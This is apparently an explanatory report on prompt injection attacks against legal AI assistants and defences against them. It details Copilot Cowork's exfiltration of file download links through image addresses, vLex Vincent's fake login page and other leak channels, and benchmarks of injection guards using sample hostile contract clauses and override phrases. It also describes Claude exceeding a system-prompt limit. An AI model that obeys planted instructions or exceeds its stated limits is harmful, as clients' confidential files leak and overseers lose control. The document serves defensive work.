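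The exception for messages to oneself could still let data out, because such a message could include images from outside websites, and Outlook or Teams would request those images when the user opened it. Copilot Cowork could also obtain pre-authenticated download links for the user's files, which let anyone who has them download the files without logging in.

The demonstration combined these features. A user uploaded a skill containing a hidden injection, then asked Copilot Cowork to review the week's work. The injection contained a claim that a service could preview the documents for the review. Copilot Cowork collected a download link for each file, put the links into image addresses on the attacker's site, and posted the result to the user in Teams. When the user opened Teams, the app requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker's site.

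The addresses carried links to the files instead of their text, so a link of a few hundred characters could give the attacker a file of any size. The user could not easily have noticed the problem in Copilot Cowork, because its activity display never showed the content of the message, even when the user clicked on the Teams action.

PromptArmor first let Copilot Cowork choose the model, and it switched between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. PromptArmor then selected Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two, and the same injection worked again. Opus 4.7 leaked more because it searched more thoroughly for documents from that week.

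The attack succeeded in all five trials, which are too few to establish a precise rate. An attack that works 55% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding five times in a row. Even so, the true rate was clearly far above Opus 4.7's 0.1% per attempt in Gray Swan's benchmark. The most likely reason is that the injection was in a skill, as in the Claude Cowork test, and not in a document to analyse. The injection took up five lines of an 81-line file, and the other lines were genuine instructions of similar length.

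Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, called preventing such leaks the biggest challenge in designing AI agents. PromptArmor published the finding as a risk in the product's design rather than a specific bug. Its report mentions no reply from Microsoft, and none appears to be public as of early December 2026. Microsoft has mitigated a different flaw in the product, which let code in a skill bypass the limits on network access. According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* (2026), PromptArmor reported that flaw on June 24, and Microsoft confirmed the mitigation on August 19.

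Administrators can block the download links by forbidding downloads for a SharePoint site or for files with a particular confidentiality label. Users can then open the affected files only in a browser, not in Word. Few law firms could accept that for contracts under negotiation, though it might suit closed matters. PromptArmor also warns about scheduled tasks, which run without the user present. A weekly review is an obvious task to schedule, and a hostile skill would then have a new chance to extract data every week.

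### The false login page in Vincent AI

The fake login form in vLex's assistant Vincent used a different kind of channel. PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* described the attack in full in December 2025. vLex counts eight of the top ten global law firms among its customers.

The hostile document was a case law study of the kind a lawyer might find online. The researchers had added a false quotation from a witness in white text at the bottom. The witness seemed to describe setting up a login system and quoted some of its HTML, the code browsers use to build web pages.

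The user uploaded the study and asked Vincent to list the direct quotations, one per line. Vincent included the false one in its list. The browser treated the HTML in that quotation as part of Vincent's page, when it should have displayed it as text. The HTML filled the window with a page from the attacker's server that imitated the vLex login screen, and the server recorded whatever the user typed there.

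A fake login page at first gives an attacker only the lawyer's password. With it, the attacker may be able to open everything the lawyer can open in the product, including matters the assistant never read during the conversation. A second login step, such as a code from the lawyer's phone, would make a stolen password less useful.

The researchers also showed that Vincent's answers could contain scripts, small programs that run in the user's browser. One script displayed the user's session cookies, the codes a website uses to recognize a logged-in user. Because vLex stored conversations, a script could run again each time the user reopened the chat.

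PromptArmor inferred from this that an attacker could have stolen data without the user clicking anything, forced the browser to download files, or taken over the user's session, but it did not demonstrate any of these. The inference is plausible because a script that can read a session cookie can often send it to another server, though another safeguard might have blocked the transfer.

The report's findings did not include a way to run code on vLex's own servers or to reach other customers' data, either of which would have been more serious. vLex quickly followed the researchers' recommendations and updated the product before they published.

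The white text contained no instructions for Vincent, although PromptArmor calls it a prompt injection. Vincent found quotations and repeated them, as the user had asked. A model that separated data from instructions perfectly would have given the same answer, so training a model to ignore commands in documents would not have prevented the attack.

The fault was in the web page that displayed the answer. Web developers call this cross-site scripting, in which a site inserts a stranger's text into its own page and the browser runs it as code. A dependable remedy is to convert the special characters in the text so that the browser displays them instead of executing them. Like a parameterised query, this works without anyone recognizing hostile text. Developers of legal assistants can therefore close this channel completely, even though they can't guarantee what the model will write.

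The researchers recommend that firms using Vincent restrict who can see document collections that may contain untrusted files, and forbid uploads from unverified internet sources. The upload ban would have excluded the study in the demonstration, but it wouldn't help with an opponent's contract or disclosure documents.

### Controls for each channel

Most of these repairs closed one route in one product. OpenAI took a broader approach with Lockdown Mode, which limits the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. It began offering the mode to personal and small-business ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that the mode does not stop a hostile document from distorting an answer. Willison approves of the design because ordinary software enforces the limits, so an injection cannot override them, but he infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings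 lack robust protection. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, says the mode suits people whose work or data puts them at higher risk, which seems to include lawyers with privileged files.

The table matches each demonstrated route with the permission that made it possible and a control that would close it.

| Channel | Example | Permission the attack relied on | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | Writer.com | The browser loads images from addresses the model writes | Display no outside images in answers |
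| Clicked link | Writer.com's "learn more" link | The model can write a link to any address | Allow only links that the software has taken unchanged from a trusted source |
| Link preview | Teams with Copilot Studio | The messaging app fetches every link the assistant posts | Turn off previews for the assistant's messages |
| Trusted site | Superhuman | The approved domain also hosts forms that anyone can create | Approve only addresses where strangers can't collect or forward data |
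| Web fetch tool | Claude's memory leak | The tool follows links on pages it has fetched | Open only addresses that the user typed or a search returned |
| Message to the user's own account | Copilot Cowork | The message needs no approval and can load outside images | Block outside images in messages the assistant sends |
| Email to an outsider | Agent Builder | The workflow can write to any address | Have a person check the recipient and the content |
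| False login page | Vincent AI | The browser runs the model's output as code | Display the output as plain text |

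## Detecting hostile instructions in contract language

A firm can screen contracts for injected instructions before its assistant acts on them. The usual tool is a prompt injection guard, a separate classifier or model that checks the text. Developers like guards because they can put one in front of an existing assistant without changing anything else. But most guards were developed for chat, where an instruction to do something odd stands out. An injected instruction stands out less in a contract, because almost every clause requires somebody to do something.

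### What a detector has to recognise

Heimann and colleagues wrote fourteen passages to insert into contracts, twelve hostile and two harmless. Five of the passages show why a hostile instruction is hard to define.

| Passage | Gives an instruction | Addresses an AI | Would mislead the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open override that tells the reader to drop its earlier instructions and answer "false" | Yes | Not by name | Yes |
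| A drafting note saying that service levels were settled elsewhere and review tools should record "false" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clause requiring any AI reviewer to record that the agreement has no service-level commitments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A statement that both sides' lawyers approved the terms and confirmed there are no such commitments | No | No | Yes, if untrue |
| A request that AI reviewers report the effective date | Yes | Yes | No |

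A passage is hostile if believing or obeying it would lead a reviewer to give the client a worse answer. A detector that looked for instructions or text addressed to an AI would flag the harmless request and miss the statement about the lawyers.

Even this test sometimes requires information outside the text. Both sides' lawyers may really have approved the terms, and only they can confirm it. Real drafts also contain leftover notes to counsel, so a misleading drafting note could reach the assistant without any attacker. A detector can flag a passage that would change the review, but a person has to find out whether the passage is true and why it is there.

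Heimann and colleagues classify the statement about the lawyers separately as an unauthorized scope claim, meaning a claim that somebody has already settled a question or moved it elsewhere. The other nine hostile passages are unauthorized review directions, which are instructions to the reviewer about what to conclude, leave out or cite.

One of the nine comes close to ordinary drafting. It requires every summary to cite a particular section as its only source on service levels. Genuine contracts often state that one section prevails over another, or that a section lists a party's only remedies. Those clauses settle the parties' legal rights, and a reviewer should report them. The hostile clause limits which parts of the contract the reviewer may use, so the summary would omit an uptime guarantee that appears in a schedule.

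### How eleven guards performed on contracts

The researchers tested eleven guards that anyone can download. Most can process only 512 tokens at a time, about a page, so they split each contract into chunks and counted the contract as flagged if any chunk scored above 0.5, the vendors' default threshold. The median contract had 13 chunks.

The team first ran the guards on unmodified contracts and counted every flag as a false positive. These were 683 commercial contracts and 510 from CUAD, a public collection of company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The team then inserted each of the fourteen passages into 60 contracts from each collection and compared every altered contract with its original. The two harmless passages, an ordinary notices clause and the effective-date request, served as controls, because a guard that reacts to any edit would score them as highly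 as the attacks.

The separation score in the table is roughly the chance that a detector rates a commercial contract as more suspicious with a review direction in it than without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random.

| Detector | False positives, commercial | False positives, CUAD | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.39% | 100% | 0.681 |
| deepset | 91.36% | 100% | 0.828 |
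| TestSavant | 78.62% | 78.04% | 0.476 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0.369 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.42% | 6.08% | 0.702 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 0.898 |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 0.700 |
| Wolf Defender | 4.98% | 4.12% | 0.648 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.02% | 0.20% | 0.729 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.59% | 2.35% | 0.504 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0% | 0% | 0.513 |
| Five text patterns | 0.29% | 0% | Not applicable |
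| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.67% | 5.00% | 0.982 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |

Four of the guards flagged so many ordinary contracts that their flags carry almost no information. Some of the guards that flagged few contracts were no more useful. For example, the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms, but inserting an attack hardly changed its scores.

Horizon Labs trained its guard on injections in documents, and it had the best separation score of the eleven. But its score for the harmless passages was 0.833, close to its 0.898 for the attacks, so it mostly detected edits to the contract, whether or not they were hostile.

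The five text patterns in the table are a simple baseline that searches for stock phrases, such as those about ignoring or forgetting earlier instructions. The team wrote them before scoring any contract. The patterns caught 22.2% of the review directions, or two in nine, and the registry contains two open overrides. No guard beat this baseline on both false positives and detection. With its threshold set to allow 1% false positives, the best guard caught only 38.0% of the attacks on commercial contracts and 31.5% on CUAD.

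### What the guards react to

To find out why the guards did so badly, Heimann and colleagues built 504 sentences by combining six purposes, five of them harmful, with different addressees, verbs, opening phrases and topics. This let them change one feature while keeping the others the same.

Opening a sentence with the stock phrase about previous instructions raised the larger Prompt Guard 2's score by an average of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a lawyer's "notwithstanding any other provision" changed it by 0.03. The purpose of the sentence mattered far less. Of the eleven guards, Wolf Defender best separated harmful sentences from harmless ones, flagging the harmful ones 27.9 percentage points more often. Only one other guard had a gap of more than 10 points. Seven guards gave a lower score to a sentence that named an AI system than to one that said "you", though for some the difference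 was tiny.

Part of the explanation is that vendors designed some guards to detect a narrower range of attacks. According to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta's documentation for the larger model, that model flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped the first version's broader label for injections as "too broad to be useful". Meta reports that the model catches 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate in its own test. On contracts, with the same allowance for false positives, it caught 21–24% of the attacks.

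Training a model to resist injection can also teach it to rely on misleading cues. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. On one set of questions, an ordinary Llama 3 model refused the second question 4% of the time. After StruQ training against injection, it refused the second question 90% of the time but still answered most of the first questions. The model had apparently learned that attacks come late in a prompt.

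A contract's length can also hide a payload. ProtectAI v1 detected three of the four openly worded payloads when the researchers tested them alone, but it flagged only 2% of the contracts containing those three, because the surrounding clauses diluted the signal. PIGuard was less affected by dilution, detecting all four payloads alone and flagging 54% of the contracts containing them. The larger Prompt Guard 2 was affected even less.

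Smaller chunks would reduce dilution, but they wouldn't help with payloads in legal language. Except for the guards that flagged most clean contracts, no guard flagged more than two of the five legally worded payloads, even when given them alone. Smaller chunks can also cause false positives. Prompt Guard 1 flagged ordinary contract text much more often in 64-token chunks than in 96-token chunks.

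A firm can't avoid these problems by choosing the guard that did best in a published test. When Heimann and colleagues changed the subject of the payloads from service levels to confidentiality, ProtectAI v2's separation score on the same commercial contracts rose from 0.369 to 0.765, while deepset's fell from 0.828 to 0.631.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) found similar instability in fifteen detectors that screen what an assistant receives from its tools, such as calendar entries and bank records. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in one benchmark and 2.1% in another. Its published training data includes 1,116 examples from the first benchmark. At its default setting, it rated a routine password confirmation as certain to be an attack, and its false alarms would have stopped 60% of the harmless tasks in one test.

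Horizon Labs' guard led both of Liu's agent benchmarks, catching 82.2% and 100% of attacks with almost no false alarms, but it flagged about one in seven commercial contracts. Liu therefore advises developers to measure false positives on the material their own assistant reads. A law firm can do this with little effort by running a guard over contracts it has already reviewed.

### Language models as guards

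A general language model can also act as a guard if a developer tells it what to look for. Heimann and colleagues asked two Claude models whether each chunk contained text planted to manipulate an automated reader. They told the models to flag a passage only if it met two criteria, one about the target of an instruction and one about its effect.

Both models did far better than the guards. Opus 4.8 separated every attacked contract from its original and did not flag the harmless effective-date request. Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, came close to Opus in separating the contracts, but it flagged the harmless request 80% of the time on commercial contracts.

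The team then combined the two in a cascade. Haiku reads every chunk, and Opus checks only the chunks that Haiku flags. Opus can remove Haiku's false alarms, but it cannot catch attacks that Haiku misses. On commercial contracts, the cascade caught 90.0% of the review directions, with no false positives on clean contracts or the date request. It cost less than a sixth as much as running Opus on every chunk.

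A simpler alternative, keeping only the flags to which Haiku assigned at least 95% confidence, did worse. It caught 84.4% of the review directions, flagged 0.53% of clean contracts and still flagged the date request 65% of the time.

None of the eleven guards usefully detected the false claims that somebody had already settled a question. The Claude models caught some, and Haiku caught more than Opus, so a second check by Opus may reject some of Haiku's correct flags on these claims.

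The results are encouraging, but none of the payloads tries to steal data, so a firm would need more evidence before relying on the cascade. The study doesn't show whether a guard would catch the concealed passage in the NDA example. The guard might spot it easily, since contracts rarely tell a reviewer to send files, or it might mistake the passage for one of the many clauses that require somebody to deliver documents.

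The attackers in the study also never revised a payload after seeing a detector catch it, and Nasr and colleagues showed that such revisions can matter a great deal. In *Blind Spots in the Guard*, Pai (2026) found that prompted detectors built on older models missed many payloads written in the style of the surrounding document, especially in legal documents. In Liu's tests, two small language models that knew the user's request caught 54–78% of attacks on agents at a 1% false positive rate, fewer than the best dedicated guards caught. The success on contracts may therefore depend on using a strong model.

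The contracts were in English and mostly American, and the cascade test used one review question. Ivo, the researchers' employer, has an interest in showing that contract-review companies can manage this risk. The researchers have published their payloads and prompts, so others can repeat the part of the study that uses CUAD.

A payload can mislead a language model that acts as a guard, but it does less damage there than in the assistant. The guard has no tools and returns only a verdict in a fixed format, so a payload that misleads it reaches the assistant but can't make the guard send anything.

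### Why most alarms can be false

Attacks on contracts seem to be rare, so even a fairly accurate guard can raise far more false alarms than real ones. The share of flags that are real is:

(recall × attacks) ÷ (recall × attacks + false positive rate × clean contracts)

PIGuard, a guard that flags possible attacks, has a false positive rate of 8.64% on commercial contracts. Suppose a firm reviews 10,000 contracts a year and 10 of them contain an attack. PIGuard would raise about 863 false alarms among the 9,990 clean contracts. Even if it caught all 10 attacks, only 10 of its 873 flags, or about 1%, would be real.

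The firm would get more than three false alarms every working day, and its lawyers would check about 86 harmless contracts for each hostile one. Heimann and colleagues recommend that a guard alert a lawyer rather than block the review, but they warn that lawyers who see too many false alarms will stop paying attention.

The cascade would catch 9 of the 10 attacks. It produced no false positives in a test of 683 contracts, but its true false positive rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *f*, the chance of seeing none in 683 contracts is (1 − *f*)^683. This chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 0.44%, which is the usual 95% upper bound.

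The cascade's result may come from fewer than 683 contracts. The study presents its false positive rates as covering every contract in each collection, but Haiku's rates of 1.67% and 5.00% match one and three false positives in 60 contracts, and no whole number of contracts out of 683 or 510 gives either rate. If the cascade's zero false positives also come from 60 contracts, the upper bound on its false positive rate is about 4.9%.

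| Assumption | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, if it caught everything | 10 | 863 | 1.1% |
| Cascade with no false positives | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Cascade at the upper bound for 683 contracts | 9 | 44 | 17% |
| Cascade at the upper bound for 60 contracts | 9 | 490 | 1.8% |

The cascade may well perform much better than its worst case, but a firm would have to run it on several hundred of its own contracts to find out. The same doubt applies to the finding that Opus flagged none of the 1,193 clean contracts, and so to what it implies about how rare real attacks are.

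Long contracts make false alarms more likely, because each chunk is another chance for an error. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of chunks and its errors are independent, it will flag 12% of contracts with 13 chunks and 63% of those with 100. Clients with long agreements could therefore get slower service even if their contracts are no riskier.

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested existing detectors on 10,000 real résumés, 100 of which contained hidden injections. DataSentinel found 87 of the 100, but only 0.9% of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged more than 9,000 résumés. Prompt Guard raised far fewer false alarms but found only five of the 100. Its precision of 45.5% corresponds to 11 flags in total.

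### Removing text that people can't see

Heimann and colleagues left out hidden text because they considered it a problem for the software that prepares documents. That software can check whether a file's contents match what its pages show, without judging what the words mean.

Word's Document Inspector removes text formatted with Word's own "hidden" setting. But Microsoft's *Remove hidden data and personal information by inspecting documents, presentations, or workbooks* warns that it can't detect white text on a white background. Some legal software can detect such text, as the Brazilian labour court's AI did. DISCO, which sells tools for searching documents in litigation, says its processing detects text in the same colour as the background.

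A more general method compares the extracted text with the visible text. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that does this in four steps:

1. It extracts the text and looks for passages that resemble known injections.
2. It makes an image of the part of the page where each suspicious passage should appear.
3. It runs text recognition on the image.
4. It reports any suspicious words that are in the extracted text but missing from the image.

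The tool works regardless of how the text is hidden, including white type, tiny type, text off the page and text behind a picture. It found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that contained one. It raised three false alarms on 3,257 conference papers, all caused by text recognition errors. It took an average of 68 seconds per paper.

PhantomLint's default list has ten phrases, mostly about peer review and job applications, so it could miss a hidden passage written in legal language. A firm could skip matching against the list and report all hidden text, but it would also have to deal with harmless hidden text such as watermark fragments.

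Zhang and colleagues built a detector for deliberate manipulation in résumés. It first applies simple rules about type size, colour and how much ink shows on the page, then asks a language model whether each suspicious excerpt looks deliberate. It took 1.35 seconds and cost about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, and an estimated 86% of its flags were correct. A second detector, which gave page images and extracted text to a model that can read both, was right 93% of the time but took 25 seconds. It sometimes reported plainly visible text as hidden.

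With the faster detector, the team found hidden injections in 2,030 of 196,682 real résumés, or about 1%. More than 90% of these injections contained no instruction, only extra skills or experience for the software to count. A guard that looks for commands would miss them, but comparing the visible text with the extracted text can find them. The same check could also find a hidden sentence in a contract that misstates a liability cap.

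The comparison has to happen before software converts the file to plain text. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) measured the difference this makes on artificial one-page documents. Prompt Guard, which received only extracted text, found 25% of the hidden injections. A detector that also used the PDF's structure found 971 of 973, but wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 clean files. It did much worse on one unfamiliar hiding method, acrostics that spread an instruction across the text.

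An assistant that reads only the text recognized on the page doesn't need to compare it with the text stored in the file. According to Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge*, the company's legal assistant CoCounsel runs text recognition on every imported Word and PDF document, which captures only text "visible to the human eye".

This is the vendor's own description, without test results. The design is sound, but text recognition doesn't exactly match human vision. Murray found that a common recognition program could read almost-white grey text on a white page that a person could not read. PhantomLint therefore blurs low-contrast areas before reading them. Thomson Reuters doesn't say whether CoCounsel does anything similar.

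None of these methods catches a visible clause, because its words are both in the file and on the page.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports a small test with 104 artificial documents and a simulated screening program. Every payload that escaped detection had been left visible. With all the filters on, 16.7% of the attacks still changed the result. Barach sees a dilemma for the attacker, who must either hide the instruction and risk detection by software or show it and risk detection by a person. A job applicant does face this dilemma, because a recruiter who sees a line telling an AI to give top marks will recognize the attack. The dilemma is weaker for a contract drafter, who can write the instruction as one more clause in a long agreement that the lawyer may have given to the assistant to avoid reading in full.

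## Limiting what a deceived assistant can do

Guards miss some hostile instructions, and even the best models follow a few of those that get through. A cautious firm can assume that the supplier's NDA has already deceived its assistant, and look for controls that would keep the pricing memo inside the company even when the model tries to send it out.

### Rules in a prompt and rules in software

Anthropic's add-ins for Excel and PowerPoint had a rule that was stated in the system prompt but not enforced by the software. In 2026, Pluto Security read the data that the add-ins sent to Anthropic's servers. According to the system prompt, Claude could not send emails or messages, or connect to outside services. But the list of tools Claude could call, which was in the same data, included connectors the user had set up elsewhere on their Claude account. These could draft Gmail messages, create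 calendar events and post in Slack.

When a user asked Claude in PowerPoint to send a calendar invitation, Claude first offered to make a slide of one instead. It went ahead with the invitation after a single follow-up message, even one that only asked whether it had a calendar connector.

The user wanted this action, so the test was not an attack. Pluto Security describes no case in which text inside a document had the same effect. Anthropic says the passage in the prompt is product guidance, not a security control. A firm that treated it as a control would wrongly believe that its spreadsheets were cut off from email.

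The software could enforce the rule by leaving the connectors off the list or refusing to carry out the calls. No wording in a document could then make Claude post in Slack. Enforcement is especially important here because, according to Pluto Security, neither Microsoft 365's audit tools nor Anthropic's enterprise audit logs record what the add-ins send. A firm investigating a leak would have to rely largely on the connected services' records.

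### The Rule of Two

A firm can make data theft much harder by never letting one session combine all three elements of the lethal trifecta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
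- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's outward channel because it also covers making changes. Suppose an assistant reads counterparties' drafts and internal advice, and can edit the firm's contract templates but can't contact anyone outside. It lacks the lethal trifecta but still breaks the Rule of Two, and malicious instructions in a draft could make it corrupt a template.

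The NDA review could satisfy the rule in three ways.

| What the firm removes | How the assistant works | What the lawyer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads only the firm's own documents | Any review of the supplier's draft |
| Private data | It can open the NDA and the standard terms but nothing else | Comparison with earlier deals and internal advice |
| Outward actions | It reads everything but can only display plain text | Emails and signature requests from the assistant |

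A session can also switch from web access to confidential documents, as long as it can't switch back. The assistant could research the supplier on the web, then lose web access for the rest of the session before it opens the pricing memo. An injection from a web page might still be in the context window, but the assistant would have no way to send the memo anywhere.

Meta's example of a safe email assistant may write to trusted recipients without approval. In the NDA example, this exception would allow the memo to leak. Meta acknowledges that an agent can follow the rule and still give false answers, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

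### Least privilege by matter

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its current task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, applies this principle to agents with the example of an assistant that processes invoices. The assistant finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may be within its permissions, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. OpenAI therefore recommends tying access to the task, with short-lived credentials that work only for a particular resource.

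Law firms already divide their files by matter, so the matter is a natural unit for such limits. *Agents and Ethical Walls* (Pereyra, 2026), an article on the website of the legal AI company Harvey, called information barriers the most important unsolved problem in legal AI. A lawyer using a chat assistant controlled what went in and out, but agents can now work through a whole data room without a person directing each step.

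Harvey has since connected its product to Intapp Walls, software that firms use to record who may not see which matters. Intapp says that Harvey now enforces these restrictions automatically in its Assistant, Vault and Spaces tools, and that more than 70 of the 100 US firms in the Am Law ranking rely on Walls. According to Blockchain.News' *Harvey AI Tackles Legal Industry's Biggest AI Problem*, Harvey confines each agent operation to one client matter and applies the restrictions when retrieving documents.

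These are vendors' descriptions of their own products, not the results of outside tests. Limiting access by matter would still let the assistant open the pricing memo, so the firm would also need a narrower limit, such as allowing the review task to open only the NDA and the standard terms.

OpenAI warns against skipping this step even if a person approves every outgoing email. If the assistant has already read a sensitive file, reviewing the email doesn't undo that, and the file's contents may leave by another permitted route.

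### Human approval of outward actions

Administrators of Claude's legal plugin can require approval for connector actions or block them entirely. PromptArmor advises law firms to turn off two options in particular. One lets Claude run commands, edit files and browse websites without asking. The other lets users choose "always allow" for a connector's tools, so that later calls run without approval.

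An injection can't skip an approval that the software enforces, but the person asked may still approve a harmful action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode, in which Anthropic's software judges actions in the user's place, caught 89% of the dangerous commands.

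Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and the testers had no real projects to protect. A lawyer reading a short email to a known person may well do better than a programmer reading a long command, but in the NDA example the lawyer would also have to open the attachment.

Automatic approval could relieve tired reviewers. Willison reports that Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts with 72 indirect injection scenarios, and that none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation and notes that auto mode would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. The tests concerned programming, and nobody appears to have published a similar test for outgoing legal documents.

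How well approval works also depends on how often the software asks for it and what it shows. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) suggests that approval prompts display the origin and confidentiality of the data involved. The lawyer would have a reason to stop if the prompt showed that the attachment was an internal pricing document and that the suggestion to send it came from the supplier's file. Software can produce such a prompt only if it tracks where data came from.

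### Patterns that separate planning from reading

A developer can also prevent a contract from influencing which actions the assistant takes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The legal examples in the table are illustrative.

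| Pattern | How it works | Legal example | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never reads the results | Open the right form for a request | Nothing, because the model doesn't read it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Read an NDA and email a summary to a named colleague | Change what the email contains |
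| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Find the contracts that renew automatically | Falsify the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | Extract a notice address for use in an email | Supply a false address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it | Compare two contracts and file the result | Falsify values that the program handles |
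| Context minimization | Software deletes text from the context once the model has used it | Turn a client's question into a database search, then delete the question | Influence the search |

Map-reduce suits due diligence, in which a buyer's lawyers check hundreds of contracts for the same few points. If a separate model reads each contract and can answer only yes or no, a hostile contract can cause wrong answers about itself but can't affect the answers about the others or add a task.

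Every pattern rules out some tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this necessary because they think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

### How CaMeL works, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) identifies a flaw in the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023, and introduces Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which builds on that pattern. Willison explains the flaw using the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and both Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planning model never reads the notes, but the model that extracts the address does. A hostile sentence in the notes can therefore replace Bob's address with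 another, and the planning model will send the document there.

CaMeL addresses this by recording where every value came from. Suppose the lawyer in the NDA example asks the assistant to list the supplier's changes and email the list to the address in the notice clause.

First, a planning model reads the lawyer's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the NDA. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. In simplified form, the program looks like this:

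```
nda     = open_file("returned NDA")
terms   = open_file("standard terms")
changes = reader("List the changes", nda, terms)
address = reader("Find the notice address", nda)
send_email(to=address, body=changes)
```

Next, an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When it reaches a line with "reader", it passes the text to a quarantined model. This model can read the NDA but has no tools, so it can only return a value, such as an email address.

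The interpreter tags each value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tag, one for the sources of the value and one for the people who may read it. The address gets a tag for the supplier's NDA, and the list of changes gets tags for both documents.

Finally, before any tool runs, the interpreter applies a policy, a small piece of code that checks the tool, the values and their tags, then allows or denies the call. For email, the policy might require a trusted recipient. The address came from the supplier's NDA, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the lawyer.

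The hidden passage in the NDA fails before this check because the program contains no line that opens or attaches the pricing memo. The quarantined model can't add one, even if it follows the passage completely.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) give a mathematical basis for this kind of guarantee. They define a small programming language for agents, express CaMeL's design in it, and prove that changes to data labelled as untrusted can't influence any value that tests as trusted. The theorem holds however persuasive the hostile text is, but it depends on the labels being right.

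CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a long review might fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check that runs before the program starts. It examines every path the program could take and rejects the program if any path breaks a rule. For example, a rule could require a partner's approval before any signature request. If the program lacks that step, the check returns the offending path to the planning model, which can then add the approval.

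### When the contract names the right recipient

The policy has blocked an email that the lawyer wanted to send. Contracts name the people who should receive notices, and the address in the NDA may well be correct.

Willison describes the usual answer, in which the system sends the email if the address is already known and trusted, and otherwise asks the user. In a law firm, the software could compare the address with the client's contact records and, if it finds a match, send the email without asking.

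If there's no match, the lawyer has to decide. Checking the NDA won't help, because a hostile address will appear there exactly as the assistant reports it. The lawyer should check earlier correspondence or phone a known number. The lawyer could also avoid the question by typing the address into the request, which CaMeL treats as trusted. But an address copied from the NDA would then become trusted without anybody having checked it.

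A tag records only the source of an address, so it can't show whether the address is correct. The supplier is normally the best authority on who represents it. Checking the recipient could prevent a serious leak if an outsider altered the file on its way to the buyer. The check might not help if the supplier itself is the attacker, because the intended recipient may be its real lawyer.

For that case, the firm needs a rule about who may read the document, which CaMeL supports by tagging data with its permitted readers. If the pricing memo's tag lists only people inside the buyer's company, the software can refuse to send the memo to the supplier's lawyer, even at a trusted address.

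The rule would also help when the contract's text determines which documents the assistant opens. Suppose the lawyer asks the assistant to send the supplier everything that clause 4 requires. The program has to open files whose names come from the NDA, and a hostile clause could describe the pricing memo. The plan permits the assistant to open the memo, but the reader rule prevents the assistant from sending it to the supplier.

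### Attacks that remain possible

CaMeL doesn't stop a hostile contract from causing a false summary. The quarantined model has to read the supplier's text to list the changes, and that text may cause it to leave out a new cap on liability. The program then runs as planned and displays an incomplete list, with nothing in the tags to show the omission. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out the same weakness in an assistant that emails a user's schedule to their boss, where hostile text in the calendar can't add a recipient but can still rewrite the schedule.

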